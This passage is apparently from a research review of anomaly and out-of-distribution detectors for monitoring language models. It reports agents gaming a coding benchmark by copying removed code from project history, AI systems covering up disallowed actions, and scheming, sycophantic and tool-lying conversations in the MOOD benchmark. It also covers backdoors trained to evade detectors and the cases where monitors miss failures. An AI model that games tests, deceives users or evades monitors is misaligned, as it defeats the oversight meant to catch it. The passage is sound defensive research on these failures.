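Without retraining, the same method also detected jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). It caught 92% to 100% of one well-known type and 62% to 100% of a milder one based on role-play. It also caught every prompt injection (an instruction hidden in material the model has to process) that was written in ordinary language.

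But much of this may not come from detecting unusual reasons. Jailbreaks stood out mostly in the earliest layers, which Min and colleagues attribute to their odd wording. The detectors always caught code injected into emails, where code is out of place. When code was injected into questions about code, the detector caught only 43% of it on Llama, but 100% on the larger Qwen model. Backdoors are more promising evidence, because they usually stood out in middle or late layers.

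The method also needs clean examples from the domain where the model will be used. Ordinary instructions did not work as a reference for emails or programming questions. So the detector still responds to harmless changes of subject, which looking for unusual reasons was supposed to prevent.

The false-alarm rate in the backdoor tests was 12% to 16%, which would be far too high for a busy service.

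Min and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method and trains the backdoor to avoid it. Light training pressure made no difference. Under the strongest pressure they tried, 76.5% of triggered prompts got through for one type of backdoor, but the share rose only to 16.5% and 4.0% for the other two.

### Asking whether trusted examples explain the answer

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) test whether the model's answer depends on the same weights as its answers to trusted examples. They don't use activations at all, partly because an attacker can disguise them.

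One method uses many slightly altered copies of the model and records how well each copy still predicts the original answers. If two answers come from the same mechanism, damaging that mechanism should hurt both. Suppose four altered copies change the loss on a trusted example by +1, −1, +2 and −2. Changes of +0.5, −0.5, +1 and −1 on a new input would have a correlation of 1 with these, which suggests a shared mechanism. Changes of +1, +1, −1 and −1 would have a correlation of 0. The basic score is the new input's average correlation with all the trusted examples, and an input with a low score counts as anomalous.

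This at least gives "the same reason" a definite meaning. It also reached an AUROC of 98% or more for every type of backdoor tested in language models, even when the models had been trained to hide the backdoor from activation-based detectors.

Keenan and colleagues explain this success by arguing that a stealthy mechanism must rely on weights that can change without affecting normal answers, because otherwise ordinary testing would probably reveal it. This is plausible for a backdoor, which somebody adds to a working model, but less convincing for scheming. A model that plans its honest and dishonest answers with the same mechanism would depend on much the same weights for both, so the correlation might stay high.

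### ARC's program in 2026

ARC itself has moved away from building such detectors. It wanted a mathematical account of explanations first, but Christiano wrote in 2022 that no adequate one existed yet. In 2025 ARC switched to the more concrete goal of predicting a network's outputs more accurately than one could by running it on random inputs (described in ARC's *Competing with sampling*).

ARC has since achieved this for one simple case. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes a way to estimate the average output of a simple type of network without running it. For wide networks, the estimates are more accurate than those from random sampling. But these networks have random weights and have not learned anything, and ARC calls the result an early step.

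Mechanistic anomaly detection is now an optional part of the plan. Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. He says he cannot explain how it would work and that research on it is mostly on hold, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic.

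Christiano returned to ARC in 2026 as executive director. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes the program as two bets. The first is that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he gives less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

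He still believes that explanations would let developers train models based on what causes good results, such as the diamond being safe, rather than on whether the results look good. But ARC has spent little time on this recently, because he expects finding explanations at all to be the main obstacle.

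## Tests on safety failures in language models

Researchers have also tested detectors on failures closer to the ones that worry developers, such as assistants that lie about their actions or flatter users into bad decisions. These tests must distinguish novelty from harm. A conversation is novel if it is unlike the detector's reference data, and harmful if the assistant does or encourages something bad. Feng and colleagues give the example of an assistant telling a knock-knock joke in Swahili, which is harmless but unlike the English reference data. In their example of a harmful conversation that isn't novel, an assistant lists countries whose people supposedly score low on intelligence tests, which is typical of the unsafe conversations in the training set.

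A fair test must include novel harmless conversations. If all the harmless conversations were familiar and all the harmful ones were novel, a detector that flagged everything new would look excellent.

### Seven withheld failures

Commercial guard models have learned from so many known failures that it is hard to find a new one to test them on. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on a deliberately narrow set of 85,164 conversations. They took prompts that Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic, had a language model answer them with varying degrees of harmful intent, and sorted the results into safe and unsafe. They then tested the guard models on seven kinds of failure kept out of the training set. They call the benchmark MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution.

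They combined each guard model with an OOD detector by adding the two scores:

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ S_OOD(x).

One detector is the Mahalanobis distance between the guard model's activations on a conversation and its activations on safe training conversations. Another is perplexity, measured by a language model trained further on the safe conversations. λ was set to the largest value that did not reduce recall on familiar kinds of harm, so the withheld failures did not influence it.

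These are the shares of harmful conversations caught with Gemma 2 9B, at a threshold that flags 1% of familiar safe conversations:

| Harmful conversations | Guard alone | With Mahalanobis distance | With perplexity as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of harm | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lies about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
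| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven withheld kinds | 31.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues report the average of all eight rows, including the familiar harm. On the withheld failures alone, recall is lower, but adding both detectors improves it by about the same amount, 8 points.

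Most of that improvement comes from jailbreaks, scheming and sycophancy. On deceptive tool use and insecure code, none of the nine methods tested reached 20%. This is disappointing because Feng and colleagues use a lie about a failed operation to explain why OOD detection should help, yet the best combination that included an OOD detector caught fewer than 3% of such lies.

Some of the failures the detectors caught may be easier to detect than they sound. In one scheming example, the assistant writes in its visible notes that its goal is to encourage the user to self-harm. A real schemer might not write this down. The guard may also have seen some "controlling" behavior in training. Feng and colleagues had a language model search the guard's training data for the withheld failures. It found controlling behavior in 7.8% of the conversations it checked and each other kind of withheld failure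 in under 3%, but they attribute most of these matches to the language model's errors.

The gain from Mahalanobis distance also depends on which activations it uses. The 44.8% comes from the guard model's activations at the last token. Feng and colleagues tried five other versions, which averaged over tokens, took the maximum, or used the model before guard training, and these reached only 39.3% to 40.6%. Using the last token makes sense because the guard model learns to make its judgment there. But if the team picked this version because it caught the most withheld failures, the result is somewhat inflated.

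The gain is smaller at a stricter threshold. When the monitor may flag only 0.5% of familiar safe conversations, the guard alone averages 33.7% over the eight sets, and adding both detectors raises the average to 35.5%.

### Why the detectors missed lies and bad code

Perplexity failed on the tool conversations because a lie about a failed operation contains only a few unusual tokens, and averaging over the whole conversation hides them. A sycophantic reply, by contrast, is full of extravagant praise, so many of its tokens are surprising.

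To understand the Mahalanobis results, Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of a guard model based on Qwen2.5-32B in two dimensions. Familiar conversations fell mostly along a line running from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling conversations fell along the same line. The guard model apparently represented these conversations much like familiar kinds of harm, which helps the guard but leaves little for an OOD detector to add.

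Feng and colleagues report that Mahalanobis distance helped most on failures such as deceptive tool use and insecure code, but this is true only in relative terms. Recall rose from 0% to 3.2% on insecure code and from 0.6% to 3.6% on deceptive tool use, compared with a rise of 22 percentage points on jailbreaks.

The detector missed nearly all of the conversations that looked most foreign in the plot, which is a little odd. The guard model may have been very confident that they were safe, in which case its low score would cancel much of the high distance when the two are added. The plot also shows only two dimensions, and a conversation can be unusual in those while its total distance is ordinary.

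Feng and colleagues suggest that a guard model's representations can lose distinctions that did not matter in training. For example, a guard model whose training never required it to distinguish secure from insecure code may represent the two in nearly the same way. Li and colleagues found the same problem in image classifiers.

### Larger models and more varied training data

Feng and colleagues also tried training the guard model on more kinds of failure. For each withheld failure, they added the other six to the training data and measured recall on the one left out. The table gives averages over the seven withheld failures, calculated from their detailed results:

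| Model | Guard alone | With both OOD detectors | Guard trained on the other six failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21.5% | 29.9% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.0% | 31.7% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 28.5% | 37.0% | 41.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.4% | 27.4% | 36.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.3% | 39.2% | 51.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 32.9% | 33.3% | 50.0% |

In the Qwen family, bigger models did better with and without OOD detectors. The smallest model with both detectors slightly beat a guard model 20 times its size that had no detectors, so the detectors improve performance with little extra compute. The trend did not hold in the Gemma family, where the 27B model gained almost nothing from the detectors. Feng and colleagues suspect they trained this model poorly because they used the same training settings for every size.

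In all six models, the labeled examples of other failures helped more than the OOD detectors did. The examples even improved recall on failures that seem quite different from the labeled ones. On Gemma 2 9B, for example, recall on scheming rose from 37.1% to 81.6%, but recall on insecure code reached only 1.9%.

Feng and colleagues give these gains less weight because some of the withheld failures resemble each other. Two of them involve tools, so training on one helps with the other. To allow for this, they took six guard models, each trained on a single extra failure, and counted the conversations that at least one of them caught. A single model trained on all six failures clearly beat this baseline on scheming and hidden tool use, but not on most of the other failures. The comparison is rather demanding for the single model, since six models that each flag 1% of safe conversations can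 together flag up to 6%.

A developer can do both, but should probably collect more kinds of known failure first if there is time, even if the aim is to catch unknown ones.

### Harmless conversations in Swahili

For their Swahili test of benign novelty, Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations and kept the threshold that flags 1% of familiar safe ones. The left-hand figures in this table are again averages over the seven withheld failures:

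| Added to the Gemma 2 9B guard model | Withheld failures caught | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.3% | 0.0% |
| A language model's rating of its own certainty | 34.0% | 1.1% |
| Perplexity | 36.3% | 10.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 38.1% | 98.4% |
| Perplexity and Mahalanobis distance | 39.2% | 97.8% |

With Mahalanobis distance, the monitor flagged 98.4% of the harmless Swahili conversations but only 1.8% of the insecure code. Like image detectors in full-spectrum tests, it responded far more to a change in appearance than to the change it was meant to detect.

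Perplexity gives most of the improvement that Mahalanobis distance does, with far fewer false alarms. Mahalanobis distance catches about 2 more harmful conversations in every 100 than perplexity, but it flags nearly all of the Swahili text.

Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference data for Mahalanobis distance reduced the false alarm rate from 98.4% to 7.6%, while average recall stayed the same.

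It may seem surprising that 20 examples are enough, but Mahalanobis distance is very sensitive to a few extreme points. Suppose Swahili conversations lie d standard deviations from the center in some direction, and they make up a share ε of the reference data. Including them raises the variance in that direction from 1 to about 1 + εd², so their contribution to the squared distance falls from d² to about

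d² / (1 + εd²).

If d = 100 and the reference data contain 20 Swahili conversations out of 40,000, the contribution falls from 10,000 to about 1,700.

The detector then also becomes less likely to flag anything else that differs in the same direction. A harmful conversation in Swahili would look less novel than before, and the guard model would have to catch it with little help from the detector. The average recall in MOOD doesn't measure this effect, because the withheld failures are not in Swahili.

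### A million conversations

Harmful conversations are rare on most services, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful, spread evenly over the eight harmful sets in MOOD. A monitor with 45.7% recall catches about 46 of them. If it also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless conversations, it raises 9,999 false alarms, so about one alarm in 220 is real.

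Now suppose that 1% of the traffic, or 10,000 conversations, is harmless but novel, and that the monitor treats it the way it treated Swahili:

| Monitor | Harmful conversations caught | False alarms | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 39 | 9,899 | 1 in 256 |
| With perplexity | 43 | 10,989 | 1 in 256 |
| With perplexity and Mahalanobis distance | 46 | 19,679 | 1 in 432 |
| With Mahalanobis distance, after adding 20 examples | 45 | 10,659 | 1 in 239 |

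The last row assumes that all the novel traffic is of one kind. If it consisted of 500 kinds with 20 conversations each, a developer who had collected 20 examples of one kind might never see that kind again.

The monitor could still be useful despite these numbers, because a company could pass the flagged conversations to a slower, more careful model instead of to people. Checking 20,000 conversations that way is much cheaper than checking a million. But this only works if the second model can recognize a harm that nobody described to it.

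For half of all alarms to be real, the monitor could flag only about 46 of the 999,900 harmless conversations, a rate of 0.005%. MOOD's 2,160 familiar safe test conversations are too few to measure a rate that low.

### Detectors fitted to safe activations

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, ask how well a detector can do with only safe examples and no guard model. Their method is meant to reduce dilution. They reason that a language model represents many concepts, but only a few are active in any one reply and similar replies activate much the same ones, so a detector could ignore most of the representation.

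The simpler of their two detectors works as follows:

1. Record the language model's activations at the last token of its own reply, for about 206,000 safe examples.
2. Convert them with a sparse autoencoder that has 16,384 items in its dictionary.
3. Sort the safe examples into 50 to 200 clusters, so that each cluster contains similar replies.
4. Keep only the items that are active most often in the safe data. Depending on the model, this leaves between 25 and 400 items.
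5. For a new reply x, find the nearest cluster center μ and add up the differences over the set M of remaining items:

S(x) = Σ_(j in M) |z_j(x) − μ_j|,

where z_j(x) is the strength of item j.

The other detector learns a separate set of items for each cluster. It measures how badly those items reconstruct the original activations.

Chen and colleagues tested both on requests for harmful content, hateful language and jailbreaks. They also trained a linear probe on labeled safe and unsafe replies, to show what is possible when the harms are known. These are the average AUROCs:

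| Model | Shared items | Items learned per cluster | Mahalanobis distance | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 76.2% | 79.4% | 75.6% | 98.2% |
| Ministral 8B | 91.4% | 89.6% | 89.2% | 99.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 93.7% | 91.2% | 91.3% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 91.5% | 91.7% | 91.4% | 99.3% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 90.0% | 91.9% | 84.3% | 99.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 85.6% | 90.4% | 90.1% | 98.3% |

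On the five larger models, detectors given no labeled examples of harm did fairly well. But the new methods were only slightly better than Mahalanobis distance, except on GPT-oss. An ordinary Gaussian mixture beat both new methods on Qwen3 and GPT-oss.

The probe's lead is much wider at a fixed threshold. When each detector is allowed to flag 5% of safe replies, the probe catches 88% to 96% of the unsafe ones, compared with 26% to 68% for the detector with shared items and 26% to 64% for Mahalanobis distance.

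The evidence that sparsity must be local is mixed. When Chen and colleagues gave each cluster its own most frequent items, average AUROC on the larger models fell from 90.4% to 79.0%. Learning the items for each cluster gave 90.9%, but Mahalanobis distance reached 89.3% without clusters or a sparse autoencoder.

Selecting items by how often safe replies activate them also has the drawback that the score leaves out any item safe replies almost never activate, even if a harmful reply activates it. Chen and colleagues found that safe and unsafe replies in the same cluster activated nearly the same selected items and differed mainly in how strongly they activated them. That explains how the detector can work on these harms, but a new harm might differ in the items that the detector discards.

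Chen and colleagues chose the numbers of clusters and items by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples. A developer with only safe data would not know which numbers to pick, and the choice can matter a great deal. On Ministral, 50 clusters gave 91.4%, but 25 or 100 gave only about 77%.

They also prove that, under certain conditions, enough safe data brings the detector close to what it would be with unlimited safe data. They note that this doesn't show whether harmful replies will get high scores, since that also depends on the harmful replies.

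### Calibration on a few examples

Chen and colleagues then added two kinds of harmless text that the detector had not seen: everyday sentence completions and ordinary requests for help. The shared-item detector's AUROC fell to between 26.5% and 75.0%, depending on the model. On three of the six models it was below 50%, so the detector tended to rate harmless replies as stranger than harmful ones. At a threshold that flags 5% of familiar safe replies, it flagged 12% to 92% of the new harmless ones.

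The added harmless text may not explain the whole drop. At that same threshold, recall on harmful replies was 0% to 30% in this test and 26% to 68% in the main one, but adding harmless text does not change which harmful replies exceed the threshold. Recall probably differs because the main test gives the three kinds of harm equal weight, while this one pools all the examples, so the largest kind counts most.

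To repair the detector, Chen and colleagues rescale its score separately in each cluster c:

g(x) = a_c S(x) + b_c.

They fit a_c and b_c using labels for 1% of the unsafe replies and 1% of the new harmless ones, along with half of the familiar safe replies. For clusters with few labeled examples, the fitted values stay close to those from a single fit to all the data. After this step, both detectors had an AUROC above 96% on every model and flagged at most 4.1% of the new harmless replies.

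Calibration works because unsafe replies and new harmless replies concentrate in different clusters. On each model, between two and nine clusters contained half of the unsafe replies, and between one and three contained half of the new harmless ones, with no overlap between these two sets of clusters. Calibration can therefore raise the scores in some clusters and lower them in others. The multiplier a_c can be negative, in which case replies closer to the cluster's center count as more dangerous.

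The calibration used one percent of the unsafe pool, or about 3,100 of its roughly 314,000 replies. The test replies came from the same pool and had the same kinds of harm. After this calibration, the method is no longer detecting the unforeseen in any strict sense, because it has learned which regions contain known harms and which contain known harmless text.

Lee and Kang's image classifiers lost most of their advantage on a new OOD collection, which is a reason for caution here. A stricter test of calibration would use labels for hateful language and requests for harmful content, then measure how well the detector catches jailbreaks.

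The supervised probe also reached 95.3% to 98.1% with the same small set of labels, so the calibrated detectors did only a little better than an ordinary classifier. They may still be useful when labels are very scarce, since the shared-item detector had an AUROC of 73% to 89% with about ten labeled unsafe examples.

Calibrating only on new harmless text would be easier to defend as novelty detection, because it requires no assumptions about what the harm looks like. Adding Swahili conversations to the reference data in MOOD is an example. Chen and colleagues recommend against using unsupervised detectors in place of supervised ones. They warn that an operator annoyed by false alarms may loosen the threshold and miss more real harm.

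### A more optimistic result

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from safe text alone. Its detector, T3, doesn't look inside the language model it protects. T3 represents each text with three separate embedding models, which turn texts into vectors so that similar texts lie close together. It then compares the text with about 40,000 safe prompts from general instruction collections, using measures such as how many of those prompts have the text among their near neighbors.

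T3's AUROC was 96% or more on five of six collections of toxic and hateful text. When it caught 95% of the offensive texts in a collection called OffensEval, it flagged 2.0% of the safe ones, while a guard model called DuoGuard flagged 75.2%. T3 also had an AUROC of 98% on jailbreaks disguised as innocent questions from a student. That result is more impressive, because the jailbreaks were designed to look ordinary.

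The main weakness of these tests is that the safe and harmful texts came from different sources. The safe texts were instructions to an assistant, and many of the hateful ones were social media posts. A detector could separate the two without recognizing hate, just as early image detectors could rely on artifacts in the test pictures.

The same problem affects T3's results in other languages. It learned only from English text, yet its AUROC was about 98% on toxic text in 14 languages. If the safe texts in the comparison were all English, a detector that flagged everything in Hindi or Japanese would also do well. The Swahili test in MOOD shows that this can happen. Ruling it out would require including harmless text in each language.

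T3 did worse when the texts were harder to tell apart. On BeaverTails, a collection of requests for harmful content, T3's two versions had AUROCs of 61% and 73%, compared with 85% for DuoGuard. On XSTest, they had 58% and 68%, compared with 84% for DuoGuard.

In the hardest test, Ganguly and colleagues used pairs of replies to the same prompts from Anthropic's data, counting the replies people preferred as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. No method did noticeably better than chance. They attribute this to the data, because the preferred replies also contained toxic language and the two groups were nearly identical in wording. This explanation is reasonable, but an assistant's subtle failures may also differ from its good replies by only a few words.

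They conclude that detection works when safe and harmful texts occupy separate regions and fails when the regions overlap. They suggest using T3 as a fast first check and leaving borderline cases to models that can reason about intent.

### Comparing groups of agents

A developer can also look for novelty by comparing AI agents with each other instead of with a fixed set of safe examples. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, do this for agents that write software. Their tool splits each agent's work into single actions, such as running a command. A language model summarizes each action without the details of the task, and the tool places similar summaries near each other on a two-dimensional map. For each group of agents g and each point p on the map, it then computes

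Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − average of f_g′(p) over the other groups,

where f_g(p) measures how densely the actions of group g are packed around p. A large value means that this group does something there that the others rarely do. The tool doesn't decide whether the behavior is bad. It shows the most distinctive actions to a person, who does.

This approach found a problem in Commit0 that nobody had reported. Commit0 is a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from a project. One model had an unusual cluster of actions involving the project's history. The history still contained the original code, and the agents were copying it. After the maintainers fixed the benchmark, the scores of five models fell, with the largest drop, from 50.0% to 18.8%, for MiniMax-M2.5.

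A supervised monitor might well have missed this. Zhong and colleagues showed a similar action from another coding benchmark to Claude Opus 4.6, which described it as "a routine investigation step". The model identified the problem only after they gave it a report describing it.

They also measured how many actions a reviewer has to read before reaching the first confirmed case of cheating:

| Order of review | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
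|---|---|---|---|
| Most distinctive actions first | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Densest parts of the map first, without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

ImpossibleBench gives agents tasks that they can pass only by cheating, and SWE-bench gives them known software problems to fix. Comparing groups made a big difference only on ImpossibleBench. On the other two, looking at the densest parts of the map worked almost as well. The counts are also based on the assumption that the reviewer is already looking at the group that cheats, but in a real investigation, the reviewer might have to go through several groups first.

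Hodoscope avoids some of the trouble with benign novelty, because an unusual programming language doesn't stand out if every group uses it. For the same reason, it can miss misbehavior that all the groups share. It can also miss a failure that happens only once, since a single action does not form a cluster. It needs many completed runs, so it is better suited to investigating agents afterwards than to stopping one mid-run.

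Once a person has confirmed a new kind of misbehavior, they can describe it to an ordinary monitor. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating found with Hodoscope to the instructions of four language models that were checking for cheating on ImpossibleBench. The AUROC of the weakest model, GPT-4o-mini, rose from 61.9% to 68.4%. But the recall of the strongest, GPT-5.4-mini, fell from 86% to 58% at a 5% false-alarm rate. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the examples led it to focus on those particular tricks rather than check for cheating more broadly.

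## Does the record carry over to activation-space detection?

Safety researchers have borrowed many of their scores from image researchers, so it is natural to treat the record on images as a forecast for language models. This argument from precedent runs as follows:

1. Detectors fitted only on normal data proved unreliable on near shifts.
2. The cause was general, not peculiar to images.
3. Detectors fitted to a language model's activations share that cause.
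4. The novel behaviors that matter most would be near shifts, because they would resemble ordinary competent work.
5. So we should expect such detectors to miss many of these behaviors.

Researchers who cite parts of this record disagree about whether it carries over to language models. Chen and colleagues write that few people have tried anomaly detection on language models because it is known to do poorly in high dimensions, but argue that language models are an exception. Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that density models have rated inputs unlike their training data as highly likely, but still want to treat safety as an OOD problem. Li and colleagues include a language model among their examples of failure to show that the problem is not confined to images.

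### Which results to extrapolate from

There is strong evidence that detectors for ordinary image classifiers are unreliable on near shifts. With a standard ImageNet network, even the better scores ranked a familiar photograph as stranger than an unfamiliar one in more than a fifth of such pairs.

It is weaker for networks trained on more varied data, such as Fort and colleagues' pretrained transformers. By 2026, the best detectors on one such network did only about 3 points worse on near-OOD images than on far-OOD ones. A language model is more like these networks than like a thousand-class image classifier, so a forecast should probably start from the recent results.

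Recent results on the hardest cases are still discouraging. The network that did well on average accepted 65% of the images in Fi-ImageNet-1k, many of which show close relatives of familiar objects. An activation-space detector might likewise catch most new behaviors but miss the ones that look most like normal work.

### How general the cause was

Li and colleagues attribute the failures of feature-based detectors to missing features and irrelevant ones, and neither problem is specific to images. Both seem to occur in text too. Guard models apparently lose distinctions that their training did not require, and a pretrained RoBERTa detected new domains almost perfectly but barely detected new categories of news.

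Li and colleagues criticize ensembles as a remedy for images, and ensembles also did poorly on text. Feng and colleagues trained five guard models and used the highest of their five scores. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the ensemble caught an average of 37.1% of harmful conversations, compared with 38.8% for a single guard model. The five models' outputs were so correlated that the ensemble behaved much like one model.

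But missing features come from a narrow training task, and a language model's task is very broad. Features that track which character is lying help predict the next word of a detective novel, and features that detect security flaws help predict a code review. Li and colleagues deny that OOD detection is "fundamentally difficult" and say that pretraining over many classes generally improves it. Their argument about missing features is therefore much stronger for narrow classifiers than for language models.

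Language models have more in common with generative image models, which Li and colleagues also criticize. They compared flow models of several sizes trained on photographs of faces, and the models that fitted faces better were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 pictures. This is a reason to doubt that better language models will make perplexity a better detector. It is weaker evidence about detectors that use activations, because activations can contain information that isn't reflected in a text's probability.

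### Rich features and irrelevant ones

There is good evidence that activations often contain the information a detector needs. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations with labeled examples. Chen and colleagues' probes separated safe from unsafe replies almost perfectly. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes probes trained on synthetic data to recognize high-stakes conversations. Their AUROC averaged above 91% on real-world datasets unlike their training data.

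Unlike these probes, a novelty detector has no labels from which to learn which directions in the activations matter. Feng and colleagues concede that some of their withheld failures are not new relative to the models' pretraining data, but argue that guard models learn from later training which behaviors are acceptable. Their monitors missed nearly all the insecure code and the lies about tools, although the pretraining data presumably included plenty about both.

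Richer features can even make detection harder, because every irrelevant feature adds noise to a distance score. The earlier example had 512 independent features and a novelty that shifted one of them by 3 standard deviations. Some of the models that Chen and colleagues tested have activations with about 4,096 coordinates. This is what happens to the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance when the number of features grows that much:

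| Features in total | Features shifted by the novelty | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1 | 58% |
| 4,096 | 1 | 53% |
| 4,096 | 3 | 58% |
| 4,096 | 8 | 71% |

The noise grows with the square root of the number of features. With eight times as many features, the detector performs as well as before if the novelty affects about three times as many features, and better if it affects eight times as many. Detection in larger models therefore depends on whether they represent a given novelty in more features, or more strongly, than smaller models do.

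The results so far are mixed. Chen and colleagues' detectors did much better on the five larger models than on the smallest, which they take as a sign that representation quality is crucial. Feng and colleagues expect the improvement they saw in the Qwen family to continue in much bigger production models. However, their largest Gemma model gained almost nothing from the detectors, and Li and colleagues found that image networks acquired the features needed for near-OOD detection very slowly as they grew.

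Chen and colleagues directly address the worry about high dimensions. A text typically activates only about 100 of the 16,384 features in one of their sparse autoencoders, and similar texts tend to activate the same ones. They prove that the amount of safe data a detector needs grows in proportion to the number of features active among similar texts, but only with the logarithm of the total number of features. A developer could therefore double the total with far less than twice as much data.

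This is a good answer to the objection that nobody could collect enough normal data, but it only partly solves the problem of irrelevant features. If a detector narrowed 4,096 features to 100 and the novelty shifted one of those by 3 standard deviations, the AUROC would still be only about 67%. In Chen and colleagues' tests, plain Mahalanobis distance usually did nearly as well as the sparse methods.

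Ganguly and colleagues make a different case for optimism, based on the geometry of text embeddings. They measured how far the embeddings of 10,000 safe texts lay from their average and found that the distances closely matched those of a 1,024-dimensional Gaussian. In such a Gaussian, nearly all points lie in a thin shell around the average, so a text outside the shell should be easy to spot. Mahalanobis distance separated the safe texts from 2,000 toxic ones with an AUROC of 94.4%, compared with 73.3% for Euclidean distance.

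The thin shell helps when a text differs in many respects at once, as toxic posts probably do from polite instructions, but not much when the difference is narrow. In a standard Gaussian with 1,024 dimensions, distances from the mean average 32.0, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Shifting one feature by 3 of its own standard deviations increases the typical distance by only 0.14.

Training may also change what a model's activations show. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues left open whether a model trained against a detector would stop misbehaving or just learn to evade the detector.

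### Whether dangerous behavior would look ordinary

The worst failures would probably look much like normal work, because a capable system that is trying to avoid correction has a reason to disguise them. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), an account of research at Anthropic, reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. A successful cover-up is almost by definition a near shift. Failures can also look ordinary without any intent to deceive, as when agents copied answers from a project's history and another model described a similar action as routine.

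By contrast, Ganguly and colleagues argue that jailbreaks and other adversarial prompts are out-of-distribution by definition, because a prompt has to deviate from natural language to exploit a model's weaknesses. This is plausible for prompts full of gibberish, but less so for a polite request with a false cover story. The argument also doesn't apply when a model misbehaves on an ordinary request.

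A more serious objection is that behavior can look ordinary while the processing inside the model is unusual. Jenner and colleagues give the example of an AI that behaves well during training and attempts a takeover once it can. Part of the explanation for its output is then that it "now thinks it's able to succeed", an explanation that never applied in training. A detector that tracks the reasons for outputs might flag this belief as highly anomalous, even if every action looks like competent work.

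So detection depends on how near the behavior is to familiar behavior in the representation that the detector uses. The same is true of images: one network's features made fur seals look like sea lions, but another network of the same type could name most of the fur seals correctly. Anyone who argues that dangerous behavior would be a near shift has to show that it would be near in the model's activations or mechanisms, not just that it would look ordinary.

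Results from experiments with known mechanisms are mixed. Johnston and colleagues found that some detectors separated two ways of answering arithmetic questions almost perfectly, but most did no better than chance on several other tasks. Keenan and colleagues did better on backdoors in language models by testing whether trusted examples could account for an output. Their method also had the highest average score on a set of image backdoors, 0.93 compared with 0.83 for the next best method.

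Keenan and colleagues use backdoors because researchers cannot reliably obtain models that reason deceptively on their own. A natural failure may be harder to isolate than a backdoor because it might reuse mechanisms the model needs for ordinary tasks.

For example, the trusted data might include requests for help with a spy novel. To write it, the model has to represent deception, cover stories and sabotage for a harmless purpose. If the model later deceives a user, many of the same activations may appear, and the detector will already have learned to treat them as normal. The detector would have to detect that the model itself is now deceiving someone, which may be a much smaller change in the activations than deception appearing for the first time.

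### Adding a weak detector to other monitors

Detectors that miss many dangerous behaviors can still be useful as one layer among several. On MOOD, adding OOD detectors to the guard model raised average recall by 7 points. Image benchmarks usually test each detector alone, so their results don't directly show how much a detector would add to another monitor.

How much a weak detector helps depends on how it is combined with other monitors. If a developer sends a conversation for review when either the guard or the detector flags it, the detector can only add to the harmful conversations caught, though it also adds false alarms. If the detector is a first filter and a better monitor sees only what it flags, the monitor can't catch anything the detector missed. For example, if the detector flags 45% of harmful conversations and the monitor recognizes 90% of those, together they catch about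 41%.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* recommends probes as a low-compute first stage of this kind. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a similar combination in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). They found that pairing probes with prompted classifiers, which are language models instructed to judge a conversation, gave the best accuracy while using little compute. Their findings informed the probes Google now uses to detect misuse of Gemini.

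These are successes for monitoring activations, but not for novelty detection, because the probes learned from labeled examples of what to look for. Kramár and colleagues also report that earlier probes failed to generalize to important changes in production, such as much longer conversations, so they had to design new ones. Monitors trained on labeled examples are therefore also unreliable when conditions change, so a weak novelty detector may still be worth having.

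An extra layer adds most when its mistakes differ from those of the other layers. This is partly why Keenan and colleagues propose their method, which they present as giving a signal not closely correlated with those from activation-based detectors. The five guard models in the ensemble made overlapping mistakes, which limited the benefit of combining them.

Low recall is also arguably acceptable when a failure happens repeatedly, because a single detection may be enough. ARC suggested that if a treacherous turn is flagged, developers could shut the system down and retrain it on that example. If a detector catches 2% of cases and detections are independent, it has an 87% chance of catching at least one of 100 cases.

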